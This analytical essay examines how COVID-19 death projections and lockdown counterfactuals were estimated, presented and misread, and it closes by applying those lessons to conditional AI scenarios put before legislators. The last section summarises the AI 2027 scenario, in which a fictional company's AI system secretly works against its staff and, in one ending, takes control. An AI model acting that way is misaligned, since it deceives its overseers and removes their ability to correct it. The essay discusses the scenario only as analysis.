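The estimated death toll falls very quickly as R drops towards 1. A critic who thinks people would have cut transmission by 60% and a modeller who thinks they would have cut it by a third can therefore differ by hundreds of thousands of deaths, even if they agree about the virus.

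People tend to see fewer people when deaths rise and more when deaths fall, which keeps R close to 1 and deaths close to a level the public will tolerate. As an invented example, suppose that level was 500 deaths a day in the UK from April to the end of 2020, or about 270 days. The toll would be 135,000, or 270,000 if the public tolerated 1,000 deaths a day.

*What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021), a post on the Columbia University statistics blog, describes how Bendavid and colleagues tried to separate the effect of strict orders from that of milder measures. They compared growth in confirmed cases in eight countries that closed businesses and ordered people to stay at home with growth in Sweden and South Korea, which did neither. Growth slowed significantly after some measures in nine of the ten countries. After subtracting the effect of the milder measures,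 the researchers found no clear further benefit from the strict ones in any country.

Two of Imperial's modellers, Seth Flaxman and Samir Bhatt, responded in the same post. Bhatt objected to the use of confirmed cases. South Korea had tested widely from the start, while Britain had tested mainly hospital patients with suspected COVID-19, so British case counts lagged behind infections. Flaxman argued that failing to find an effect in noisy data is not evidence that there was none, and that anyone could see the effect of later lockdowns, such as Ireland's, on a graph. But Bhatt accepted that researchers could not yet reliably separate the effects of mandatory and voluntary measures, because they lacked data on compliance.

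Andrew Gelman, the statistician who writes the blog, doubted that a lockdown has one fixed effect. A government may order people to stay at home because they are ignoring the danger, or because they are already frightened and want a common rule. In the second case, the order has little effect on the spread of the virus, but it also does little extra economic damage.

Another group, writing in *Science* in December 2020, linked the dates of measures in several European and other countries to their cases and deaths up to the end of May. They found that closing schools and universities, limiting gatherings to ten people and closing face-to-face businesses each reduced transmission considerably, while adding a stay-at-home order had a comparatively small effect. Their results agree with those of Bendavid and colleagues on stay-at-home orders but not on business closures, which are also legal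 restrictions.

The timing of England's first wave is disputed too. Wood and Wit found that R had probably fallen below 1 before the March lockdown, but Ward and colleagues' survey counts against this. The team asked people with antibodies when their symptoms had begun, and the reported dates peaked in the first week of April. Symptoms appear about five days after infection, so infections would have peaked in the last days of March or soon after, after the lockdown began. But people were recalling dates from about three months earlier, and an error of a few days would be enough to change the conclusion.

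Even if R was already below 1, a lockdown could have prevented many deaths. If R stays at 0.95, each current infection leads to 0.95 + 0.95² + ... = R/(1 − R), or 19 further infections. If a lockdown lowers R to 0.8, the total is 4. The date when R crossed 1 therefore matters less than how far below 1 it would have stayed without the lockdown, which nobody observed.

### What Sweden shows

Sweden came closest in Europe to a test of voluntary caution alone, but it had some restrictions. The government banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March 2020 and of more than 50 on 29 March. Upper secondary schools and universities taught online, while schools for younger children stayed open.

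Imperial's own projection of 66,393 deaths assumed an unmitigated epidemic, so Sweden's 13,496 deaths in the first year do not test it. They are a better test of the Uppsala team's projection of more than 90,000 if, as Viscount Ridley described it, that projection assumed only that there would be no lockdown. Sweden had no lockdown, so in that case the projection was nearly seven times too high.

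In UnHerd, David Paton wrote that Imperial's modellers had predicted an unprecedented loss of life in Sweden if it refused to lock down. Like Magness in his comparison, Paton treats a scenario about how much contact people have as one about whether the law restricts it.

Sweden's deaths were low because relatively few people caught the virus. Its estimated infection fatality rate was 1.31% in April 2020 and 0.88% by January 2021. At those rates, 13,496 deaths correspond to 1.0 to 1.5 million infections, or 10% to 15% of the population. Swedes and their government had limited the spread of the virus for a year without a stay-at-home order, which is strong evidence that a country can avoid the death toll of an unmitigated epidemic without a lockdown.

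Sweden's record is weaker evidence that a lockdown would have made no difference. Clinical Trials Arena reported that Denmark had only 19 excess deaths per million people from January 2020 onwards and that Norway had fewer deaths than usual, and called Sweden's record catastrophic by comparison. Paton stressed that Sweden ended up with one of the lowest rates of excess mortality in western Europe. Both claims may be true, because they use different comparison countries and probably different periods.

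Imperial researchers also estimated what would have happened if Britain, Sweden and Denmark had exchanged policies. They inferred from deaths how transmission had changed in each country, then applied one country's pattern to another's epidemic. British deaths in the first wave would have roughly doubled under Sweden's approach, and Swedish deaths would have more than halved under Britain's or Denmark's. The method transfers the public's behaviour along with the policy, so it cannot show whether Britons under Swedish rules would have been as careful as Swedes.

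### The estimate of 3.1 million deaths averted

*Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues, 2020) contains the largest published estimate of lives saved in the first wave. The team, which included Ferguson, estimated that measures in 11 European countries had averted 3.1 million deaths by 4 May 2020, with an interval of 2.8 to 3.5 million. NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* puts 470,000 of these averted deaths in the UK, 690,000 in France and 630,000 in Italy.

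The team worked backwards from deaths to the infections that must have caused them some weeks earlier. It estimated R in each country before any measures and allowed it to change only on the dates of five types of intervention: advice to isolate when ill, advice to keep a distance, school closures, bans on public events, and lockdown. The team assumed that each type had the same proportional effect on R everywhere, except that the last measure in each country could have an additional effect. On average, R fell from 3.8 to 0.66. The model attributed an 81% reduction in R to lockdown and could not separate the effects of the other measures.

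To calculate deaths averted, the team then ran the model with R held at its starting value in each country until 4 May. This step accounts for nearly all of the 3.1 million. The comparison leaves out everything that lowered R, whether orders, advice or fear, so the estimate attributes all the lives saved by that decline to interventions. A model that let R change gradually would have produced a similar total if the comparison had still held R fixed.

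The team estimated that 12 to 15 million people, or 3.2% to 4.0% of the population, had caught the virus, which implies a combined population of about 375 million. In the scenario without interventions, about 3.2 million people would have died, or 0.85% of that population. This scenario is extreme. At an infection fatality rate of around 1%, the virus would have had to infect more than four fifths of the population before the end of April, with nobody becoming more careful.

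In *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, Flaxman and colleagues called the comparison "illustrative only" and wrote that it would overestimate deaths because people would have changed their behaviour anyway. They also pointed out that it ignored overwhelmed hospitals, which would have increased the toll. A Johns Hopkins review called the estimates credible but noted that they relied on the model's assumptions.

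Public accounts soon left out the main caveat. Imperial's announcement (Wighton, in *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*) explained that countries had applied the measures differently, but did not mention voluntary behaviour. It quoted Flaxman saying the interventions "have saved about 3.1 million lives". According to *The coronavirus response*, the Belgian state used the study in court to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives. That is about 1% of Belgium's population, so the claim assumes that nearly everybody would have caught the virus.

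Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020) called the design circular in a published commentary, *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*. If R can change only when a government acts, the model will attribute any change in R to government action. Suppose that caution lowers R from 3 to 1.5, and a lockdown a few days later lowers it to 0.75. If the model allows R to change only on the lockdown date, it will attribute the whole 75% reduction to the lockdown.

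That criticism is sound on which measure deserves the credit, but the commentary's own conclusion, that Britain's lockdown was superfluous and ineffective, is much weaker. Kuhbandner and Homburg noted that UK daily deaths initially grew by a factor of 1.54 a day and had stopped growing by mid-April, when the lockdown's effect should have begun to show, given a typical delay of 23 days between infection and death. But that delay varies widely between patients, so a sudden fall in infections appears in the death figures as a gradual slowdown that starts well before day 23. A factor of 1.54 also means doubling every 1.6 days, twice as fast as the quickest growth Ferguson reported to MPs, so the early death counts were clearly distorted and are a poor guide to R.

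They suggested that growing immunity, rather than voluntary caution, might explain the decline. But only about 4% of people had been infected, so immunity could have lowered R by only about 4%.

The model had difficulty separating the effects of individual measures, as its results for Sweden show. A Swedish team reran the original code and found that it attributed a 71% reduction in R to Sweden's ban on public events, but less than 2% to the same ban in the other ten countries. The ban was the last measure Sweden introduced. When the team changed which measure counted as the last, the model attributed the large reduction to that measure instead. The team still considered it indisputable that the measures as a whole had slowed the virus. Flaxman and colleagues had reported that lockdown still had a large effect when they let that effect vary freely between countries, but this does not solve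 the problem, since lockdown was usually the last measure.

Other critics objected to the assumption that everyone was equally likely to catch and spread the virus. When the most sociable or susceptible people catch it first, the people who remain are less likely to catch it, and the epidemic slows sooner. *The SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic in High Income Countries Such as Canada* cites work by Colombo and colleagues, who allowed for these differences and estimated 132,400 lives saved instead of 3.1 million.

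The lower estimate is probably too low. It is close to the number of people who had already died in those countries, so it implies that an epidemic without interventions would have killed only about twice as many by early May. If herd immunity had been about to stop the virus at that point, later waves should have been small. Instead, the UK's official count rose from just over 40,000 in June 2020 to 127,524 on 19 April 2021, despite further lockdowns. A more transmissible variant caused part of the winter wave, but a population close to herd immunity should still have had fewer deaths.

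### What reviews of the evidence conclude

Reviews that pool many studies have not settled how many deaths the restrictions prevented. The review that Paton cites found an average reduction of just over 3%, which would mean only about 1,500 lives saved if about 50,000 people died in Britain's first wave. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a rapid review from 2025, examined 22 studies of national lockdowns, which generally concluded that lockdowns reduced infections, hospital admissions or deaths. But 21 of the 22 were modelling studies, which the reviewers said cannot establish that a measure works, and they rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

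Much of the disagreement is about what to compare a lockdown with. If a model assumes that people would otherwise have carried on as normal, its estimate of the lockdown's effect includes the effect of all their caution. Comparisons of death rates across countries measure only the difference from places where people were also being careful. Such comparisons can also hide a real benefit, because governments with the worst outbreaks had the most reason to lock down. The same problem affects another finding Paton cites, from the journal *Health Economics*, that countries that acted earlier did not have fewer excess deaths.

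An average of 3% is also a poor guide to the effect of lockdown in any one country, such as Britain, which locked down on 23 March 2020. It combines early, late, strict and loosely observed lockdowns, and the effect of a lockdown depends heavily on its timing.

None of these figures subtracts deaths that the restrictions may have caused. Wood and Wit cite a government estimate that a minimally mitigated epidemic would have cost Britain about 3 million years of life. They compare this with a loss of at least 9 million years that followed the economic shock of 2008, while stressing that nobody could predict the loss from lockdown. A full assessment therefore has to include economic harm. The comparison does not separate the harm caused by legal orders from the harm that would have happened anyway as frightened people stayed away from shops and restaurants.

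### Why later death totals do not settle it

More than 200,000 UK death certificates had mentioned COVID-19 by the summer of 2022. In the United States, the pandemic had killed at least 1.1 million people by the time Rickards and Kilpatrick published *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates derived from serological data vary with income* (2023). Some people have used such totals to judge Imperial's projections. When the US count passed 900,000, a writer for Econlib called Ferguson's estimates "basically correct". Others could just as easily point out that 1.1 million is only half of the 2.2 million US deaths Imperial projected.

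Neither comparison is valid, because the later deaths occurred under different conditions. Imperial projected a single epidemic, lasting months, in a population with no immunity and no vaccine. By 2022 most people had some protection from vaccination or earlier infection. *The real-time infection hospitalisation and fatality risk across the COVID-19 pandemic* put England's infection fatality ratio at 0.97% in January 2021, 0.11% in November 2021 and 0.06% in April 2022. A million infections would have caused about 9,700 deaths at the January 2021 ratio and 600 at the April 2022 ratio. Imperial's scenarios also did not include new variants, which spread more easily and infected many people more than once.

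Restrictions and caution saved many lives by delaying infections, even if nearly everyone caught the virus eventually. The IFR fell over time, and someone who avoided the virus until after vaccination was far less likely to die of it.

### The range the evidence supports

The table gives approximate ranges for the two situations. The ranges combine published projections with the simple calculations above, so they are not statistical intervals. The second column ends in spring 2021, when vaccination was well under way.

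| Country | No measures and no change in behaviour | Voluntary caution but no legal restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 350,000 to 860,000 | 130,000 to 385,000 |
| United States | 1.5 to 3.4 million | 560,000 to 1.6 million |

In the first column, the lower UK figure is the London School's projection, and the upper one is Imperial's projection assuming no critical care was available. The lower US figure is Imperial's 2.2 million reduced by a third, the difference between the two British projections. The upper US figure uses the later fatality ratio estimate of 1.28% instead of the roughly 0.8% implied by Imperial's US projection.

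The lower figures in the second column are close to the deaths recorded after about a year, and would be right only if legal restrictions had made almost no difference. The upper figures assume an R0 of 3 and that people would have voluntarily halved transmission. For the UK, they also assume an IFR of 1%, in line with the later estimate by Knock and colleagues. The US range is less certain because restrictions varied so much between states.

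For Britain, a figure near the middle seems most likely. If restrictions halved the toll, as swapping British and Swedish policies in a model suggests they did in the first wave, about 255,000 people would have died by April 2021 without them. Imperial's 510,000 remains a reasonable estimate for the scenario it described. But subtracting recorded deaths from that figure would credit restrictions with saving more than 380,000 lives, well above the roughly 260,000 at the top of the range that accounts for voluntary caution.

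## Whether clearer presentation changes how projections are read

If people misread the projections of 2020 because of how scientists and officials presented them, presenting them more clearly should change how people understand them. Psychologists have run many experiments on one part of presentation, the effect of stating uncertainty. Most tested members of the public and measured trust, which is easier to measure than understanding.

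### What stating uncertainty does to trust

Scientists and ministers often leave out ranges because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested that fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. In the first, some participants read only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

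Giving a range around a number reduced trust in it only slightly, while a sentence about the uncertainty reduced it more. On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.5 without any mention of uncertainty, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence. Across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a sentence lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the people behind the number fell by 0.03 standard deviations with a range and 0.21 with a sentence. On the BBC website, a range around the unemployment rate had no detectable effect on trust.

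Those numbers described the present, but *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) also tested a projection. In May 2020, some of the study's 2,309 British adults read that Imperial's modelling projected about 591 deaths a day in the coming week, and some of these people also saw the range, 371 to 1,081. Others read an estimate of current deaths, presented in the same ways. Across the projection and the estimate, trust in the number averaged 4.2 with a range and 4.1 without one, a difference small enough to be chance. Trust averaged 3.8 when people were told, without a range, that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

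The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner ran five experiments on more than 6,000 American adults in May and June 2020. In these experiments, according to Kerr and colleagues, people who saw projected COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. Kreps and Kriner concluded that ranges may be more honest but come "at a cost of eroding public confidence".

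The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Kreps and Kriner asked about scientists in general, whereas the British researchers asked about the number and the people who had produced it. In *Should We or Should We Not Include Confidence Intervals*, Daoust and Bastien (2021) showed people a projection of total COVID-19 deaths with or without an interval on the graph, and found no difference in how reliable people thought it was or in their support for preventive measures. In an American experiment on sea level rise, adding a best and a worst case to the most likely estimate raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points, according to Stanford News (2019). The effect of a range on trust is probably small and its direction is uncertain, so concern about trust is a poor reason to leave a range out.

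Giving a range may also protect the modeller if later figures are worse. Kreps and Kriner found that people react badly to news that deaths are worse than an earlier estimate. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, tested whether giving a range first reduces this kind of reaction. In December 2020 they gave 2,165 British adults figures for the safety or effectiveness of a hypothetical vaccine, with or without a confidence interval. They then gave everyone worse figures that were still just inside the interval. People who had seen the interval lost less confidence in the vaccine, and seeing it had not significantly reduced their confidence at the start.

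This protection works only if the bad news falls inside the range. The range Ferguson gave the BBC and IHME's mid-April interval were both too low to provide it. When a published interval is too narrow, the public sees both the estimate and its stated range turn out to be wrong.

### Whether readers take in the range

Ranges may leave trust intact partly because readers ignore them. Kerr and colleagues also asked people how uncertain they thought the Imperial projection was. The average answer was 3.9 out of 7 with the range and 4.0 without it, although the top of the range was nearly three times the bottom. In the earlier experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found that people did notice a range, but halving or doubling its width did not clearly change how uncertain the number seemed.

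The stated probability seems to matter little as well. In *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)*, Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2022) showed 800 Americans the same chart of forecast COVID-19 deaths with the same shaded interval, changing only whether it was labeled a 99%, 95%, 50% or 25% interval. Trust stayed high for the 25% label, even though a well-calibrated 25% interval misses three times out of four. A legislator who reads charts this way would have learned little from IHME's intervals, which were too narrow in March and very wide in April.

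Showing several forecasts on one chart works somewhat better. In another experiment, Padilla and colleagues showed 200 Americans charts of expected US deaths in November 2021. Each chart had a single median line, a 95% interval, or two to fifteen lines from different research groups. People rated their trust from 0 to 100 and said whether deaths would rise, fall or stay the same over the next two weeks.

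People trusted the interval most and the median line about ten points less. Charts with only two forecasts were trusted least, 36 points below the interval. Trust rose with the number of lines and levelled off at six to nine. Deaths fell by 32% over the fortnight, but people who saw the interval or the median, the two most trusted charts, were less likely to expect a fall than people who saw almost any of the charts with several lines.

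Showing several forecasts on one chart can also change how much danger people perceive. Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions*, tested 34 charts of the same death data on 2,549 people. Charts with six forecasts chosen by an expert, or with all 35 available, consistently raised people's sense of the risk to themselves and others.

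The charts in experiments with competing forecasts showed several predictions of the same future, so a reader could fairly treat the space between the lines as a range of what might happen. In Report 9, the gap between 510,000 and 20,000 deaths mostly reflected how much policy and behaviour could change the outcome, and only partly what the modellers did not know, so reading its scenarios the same way would be a mistake. The experiments cannot show whether readers distinguish between these two kinds of gap.

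### How policymakers handled a condition

The closest test of whether clearer presentation changes how projections are read involved policymakers, though not legislators. *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, by Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, reports a study of 217 people who worked on climate policy, recruited at the 2015 Paris climate conference. More than half were active negotiators, and eight led their country's delegation. The researchers gave the same task to 140 European business students who had trained for a simulated negotiation.

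Participants first estimated the probability that global warming by 2100 would fall in each of four ranges: under 2°C, 2 to 3°C, 3 to 4°C and over 4°C. They were free to guess what countries would emit. Only 18% gave probabilities that added up to 100%, so the researchers rescaled the rest. Participants then saw what the main climate models projected for one emissions path, based on countries' pledges, and gave their probabilities again assuming that path.

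Anyone without private knowledge of climate models should have copied the models' figures at this point. About 19% of the policymakers did so almost exactly, and 61% moved towards them. But on average, the policymakers' answers stayed closer to their first guesses than to the models' figures. The students moved further, and 25% of them adopted the figures almost exactly. Active negotiators ended up further from the models' figures than the other policymakers.

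Bosetti and colleagues offer several explanations. The policymakers were more confident than the students in their first guesses, negotiators may have been reluctant to depart from their country's position, and some may not have taken the emissions path as given. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the models put the chance of 2 to 3°C at 70% if countries keep their pledges and 20% if they do not. A negotiator who thinks there is a 50% chance that countries will keep their pledges might answer 45%. That is a sensible forecast, but the researchers had asked for the chance if the pledges are kept, which is 70%. Knowing a lot about politics makes this substitution more tempting, so experienced legislators may not handle conditional projections better than the public does.

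The experiment could not show how many people made that substitution, because people who were stubborn or distrustful would have given the same kind of answer. The researchers would have had to ask participants what they had assumed about emissions.

One version of the chart showed the models' average and a box covering 90% of their results, and another added a dot for every model. Policymakers who saw the dots gave answers closer to the models' results for every temperature range except the highest. The students did equally well with either chart. A format that helps one group may therefore not help another. Almost all the evidence on ranges and verbal warnings comes from tests on the public, so it may not apply to legislators.

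### The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

While psychologists were testing charts, American modellers changed the projections shown in them. In December 2020, they and their public health partners set up the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub to produce projections several months ahead. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Hub ran 16 rounds between February 2021 and November 2022 and released 14 of them.

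In each round, health officials first told the coordinators which questions they faced. The coordinators then picked two uncertainties or policies and set two levels for each. For example, vaccine coverage might reach 70% or 80%, and a new variant might spread slightly or much more easily than the old one. Combining these levels gives four scenarios. A reader can compare two scenarios that differ only in vaccine coverage to see what higher coverage would change under either assumption about the variant.

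Between four and nine teams took part in each round. Every team ran its own model on the same four scenarios and gave a range of probabilities for weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths, in each state and nationally. The Hub published the scenario definitions and results on its website.

The coordinators also had to decide how to combine the teams' projections. If one model projects 100 to 200 deaths a week and another projects 500 to 600, averaging the lower limits and the upper limits gives 300 to 400, a range that neither team considers likely. The Hub averaged the probabilities instead, so the combined projection kept both ranges and showed that the teams disagreed. From the fourth round, it also dropped the most extreme values before averaging.

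### Scoring the assumptions and the models separately

Howerton and her co-authors, many of whom had worked on the Hub, scored it in two steps. They first checked the scenarios against what happened. For example, if two scenarios assumed vaccine coverage of 70% and 80%, they bracketed the true value if actual coverage reached 76%. The researchers had data to check 19 of 28 such pairs of assumptions, and 14 bracketed the true value. Both vaccination assumptions were too low in one of the failures and too high in another.

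New variants undermined the scenarios more than wrong assumptions about vaccination did. In seven of the 14 published rounds, a variant not included in the scenarios became dominant during the projection period, on average 22 weeks in (median 16). The Hub took about five weeks to publish results after finalizing the scenarios, so some of that time had passed before anyone saw the projections. Omicron arrived so quickly that the Hub never released its tenth round.

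The researchers then discarded the weeks after an unforeseen variant became dominant, which removed 79 of the 400 weeks. For the remaining weeks, they judged the models only on the scenario or scenarios closest to reality. This left 31% of all scenario-week combinations.

They scored each projection by how wide its intervals were and how badly they missed. For a single 95% interval, the standard formula is:

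score = width + 40 × distance outside the interval

A lower score is better. If a team projects 100 to 200 deaths and 210 people die, its score is 500, which is 100 for the width of the range plus 40 for each of the 10 deaths above it. A team that projected 50 to 300 would score only 250. But if 150 people die, the narrower range scores 100 and the wider one still scores 250. Modellers therefore gain nothing by giving a range that is falsely precise or too wide to be useful. The full score combines intervals of several widths.

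The table gives the results for the combined projection. A relative score below 1 means that the Hub did better than the alternative.

| Measure | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the combined 95% interval | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Outcomes inside the typical single model's 95% interval | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Score relative to assuming no change | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
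| Score relative to forecasts made four weeks ahead | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

Combining the models nearly doubled the share of outcomes inside the interval, but that share was still well below 95%. The low share for single models matters because governments in March 2020 were often looking at one model at a time. In the comparison with four-week forecasts, the Hub was at a disadvantage because those forecasts used more recent data. But it also had an advantage, because the researchers chose the most realistic scenarios afterwards, while the forecasters had only one attempt.

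The Hub was much weaker at predicting turning points. It got the direction of the epidemic right 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Officials most need a warning just before a rise, but when cases, admissions or deaths were rising, the Hub's central projection showed a rise only 24% of the time and a fall almost as often.

Separating errors in the scenario assumptions from errors in the models helps explain individual rounds. In the sixth and seventh rounds, the range of assumptions included how easily the Delta variant actually spread, yet the projections missed the timing and size of the Delta wave and scored worse than in any other period. The error therefore came from the models, which did not account for how fast vaccine protection would fade or how people would behave after a quiet early summer. In the eleventh and twelfth rounds, which covered the first Omicron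 wave, the assumptions held and the projections followed the epidemic closely for three months.

What counts as a model error, however, depends on what the coordinators specified in the scenario. Fading vaccine protection counted as a model error in the Delta rounds because the scenarios did not specify it. The thirteenth round's scenario did include it, but the models still disagreed widely because small differences in how protection faded had large effects. Ferguson's unstated assumption about care homes raises the same problem.

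Howerton and colleagues checked whether projections did best in the scenarios that proved most realistic, as they should if the models are sound. They did in 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, a less realistic scenario or a longer stretch of weeks scored as well or better, which suggests that the Hub's projections were sometimes accurate for the wrong reasons.

Several early rounds included assumptions about distancing and other restrictions, and the researchers had no data good enough to check them. This gap matters particularly for the arguments about 2020, because IHME, Imperial and the White House all relied on such assumptions. The evaluation also measured accuracy, not understanding, so a good score does not show that a governor or a reporter read the four scenarios correctly.

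Health officials did use them. The ninth round estimated the benefit of vaccinating children, and two later rounds informed the decision to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages from September 2022. In those cases the scenarios differed by the choice officials had to make, so there was less temptation to ask which one would come true.

### What committees recommended and what has changed

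In Britain, the House of Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee recommended in March 2021 that the government publish the data behind its decisions. It also wanted the Ministerial Code to require ministers to follow the official code of practice on statistics when they present data, instead of asking them to be mindful of it. In an October 2021 joint report on the lessons of the pandemic, the Health and Social Care Committee and the Science and Technology Committee criticised groupthink among ministers and advisers and called for more outside challenge to scientific advice, including from other countries.

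The UK Covid-19 Inquiry dealt more directly with scenarios. In its first report, in July 2024, it recommended that governments stop relying on a single reasonable worst case for each risk and assess a wider range of scenarios. In its second report, it found that ministers had confused scenarios with forecasts, and it recommended open recruitment of experts to SAGE and clearer communication of decisions to the public. After the regulator's complaint in 2026, the Inquiry tightened the checks on statistics in its own summaries.

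Publication would have helped most in Washington, where officials had refused to explain the White House range. It would have helped British MPs less, since they already had Report 9's tables and did not ask Ferguson which row his figure came from. The recommendation to use several scenarios goes beyond publication, because a government that plans for only one case has no other case to compare it with.

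In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up more permanent institutions for modelling, a Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics and a national network of modelling centres. Members of that network wrote *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, which explains the difference between forecasts and scenarios to health departments. Modellers have also turned the Hub's methods into shared software, the hubverse, so that new groups do not have to start from nothing in an emergency. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* cites a survey in which 45 of 50 US states and territories said predictive modelling would help them make decisions in the next emergency. The Hub continued after the period that Howerton and her colleagues scored. In June 2023 it released six scenarios reaching two years ahead, according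 to *Redefining pandemic preparedness*.

All of this primarily serves health departments. Legislators will usually learn of the results through a witness, a briefing or a newspaper, as the committees did in 2020.

### What presentation cannot change

One objection is that people in authority want a single number. Greg Clark asked Ferguson for one in March and again in June. Four scenarios, each with its own interval, do not provide one. To produce it, someone has to judge how likely each scenario is, and the politicians asking are often the people who know most about which restrictions are likely. The experiments suggest that the public has a similar preference, since people most trusted the charts that showed the least.

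The press tends to choose the largest number, as it did with Report 9's 510,000. Extreme figures also influence ordinary readers. When Padilla and colleagues added a worst-case line to charts shown to another group of Americans, the readers were less likely to expect the fall in deaths that followed. The shift was modest, from an average of −0.22 to −0.05 on a scale where −1 meant a fall and 1 a rise. Leaving out the worst case would avoid this effect, but staff at a government agency had told the researchers that they needed worst cases for planning.

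Clearer presentation is unlikely to remove the effect of political motives on how people read projections. In early April 2020, researchers showed 1,900 Americans the latest federal projection of coronavirus deaths and reminded some of them that President Trump had played down the threat. Those who were reminded were less likely to revise their own estimates after seeing the projection, and they trusted the government less. Everyone saw the same projection, so its presentation does not explain the difference. Kreps and Kriner likewise found that criticism of the models by politicians, especially Democrats, could weaken public support for using them.

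Prior beliefs may also affect how people react to stated uncertainty. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, expected a statement of uncertainty to reduce trust more among people who already agreed with the evidence. If so, a modeller who adds a range may lose trust among people who already accept the projection without persuading those who don't. The evidence is mixed, since van der Bles and colleagues found that people for and against immigration reacted the same way to a range around migration figures.

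These objections give strong reason to doubt that a better chart would have settled the arguments of 2020, but it could still have helped, because even unbiased readers could have made many of the errors. A written definition of each scenario, visible to everyone in the room, would have kept the conditions from shifting at the White House briefings and supplied the time limit missing from Ferguson's figure of 20,000.

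Labeling a projection with its assumptions is probably not enough. The heading on IHME's page included the words "assuming full social distancing", and people still read the figure as a forecast. The page showed only that scenario. A second curve for states that distanced late or not at all would have shown readers how much the projection depended on distancing. No experiment has yet tested this on legislators, but researchers could easily run one by showing half of them one curve and the other half two, then asking which assumptions are behind each number.

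## Presenting conditional AI scenarios to legislators

Projections about artificial intelligence now reach legislators much as projected death tolls did in 2020. A researcher or company head says what AI systems will be able to do by some date, or what harm they may cause, if developers and governments carry on as they are. Legislators can change that condition, and some are worried enough to want to. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency" after insiders at the AI company Anthropic warned that AI could end humanity.

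### Amodei's warning to the Senate

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023. His statement, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), dealt mainly with biological weapons. Making them requires some knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. Amodei said AI systems could already supply part of it, though unreliably. Extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years, he saw a substantial risk that they would supply all of it "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

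That projection was conditional, and the condition was in the same sentence as the date. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, had read the written statements. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), he said in his opening remarks that several witnesses had put the timeline for the most severe biological dangers at two years, and that it might be shorter. He did not say that this timeline assumed a lack of guardrails. Amodei then read out a shortened statement and also left the condition out of the sentence that gave the date.

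This probably did little harm at the hearing. Blumenthal brought up the danger to argue for a new regulator, and Amodei went on to ask for mandatory safety tests, so both treated the outcome as something the law could change. Newspaper readers had fewer signs that it could be changed. The Washington Times (2023) reported a warning that new AI tools "will fuel the proliferation of bioweapons". IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* gave the timeframe as "in as little as two years". Fox News did not mention guardrails in its opening sentence either, but a repost, Mammoth Times' *AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns*, includes the words "if left unchecked" in a sub-heading.

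Amodei explained part of his extrapolation. He measured the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the efficiency of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. The low figures multiply to nearly sixfold growth a year (2 × 1.4 × 2), or about 32-fold after two years. The high figures multiply to twentyfold growth a year (5 × 2 × 2), or 8,000-fold after three years.

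These figures measure the inputs to AI, but not how much those inputs would have to grow before AI could fill in the missing steps in making a weapon. Having them is like knowing an epidemic's doubling time but not its fatality ratio. To connect growth to weapons, Amodei relied on a six-month study with biosecurity experts, which he described only in outline. He offered senators a private briefing on the rest.

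Amodei's two-to-three-year period ended in July 2026, but his projection is hard to evaluate. He projected a capability, so the absence of an attack would not refute it. His condition was also vague, because Anthropic had already added safeguards to its own system when he testified and he did not say what would make safeguards "appropriate". Testers could answer part of the question by switching off a model's safeguards and measuring how many of the steps it can supply.

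### *AI 2027* and its headline year

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). This detailed story about the next few years follows a fictional American company whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. By September 2027, its newest system is better at AI research than any human. Staff find signs that the system is working against them, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it. The company keeps using it in the "race" ending, while in the "slowdown" ending it stops and humans stay in control.

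AI 2027 splits into two endings at a decision, which is a good way to show what the decision could change. IHME's single curve of April 2020 had no such split. But both endings share the same dates up to the split, so comparing them doesn't show how likely those dates are. Kokotajlo and his co-authors said their goal was "predictive accuracy", and also that they were depicting one of many possible futures. The story is therefore a forecast up to the split and two conditional projections after it.

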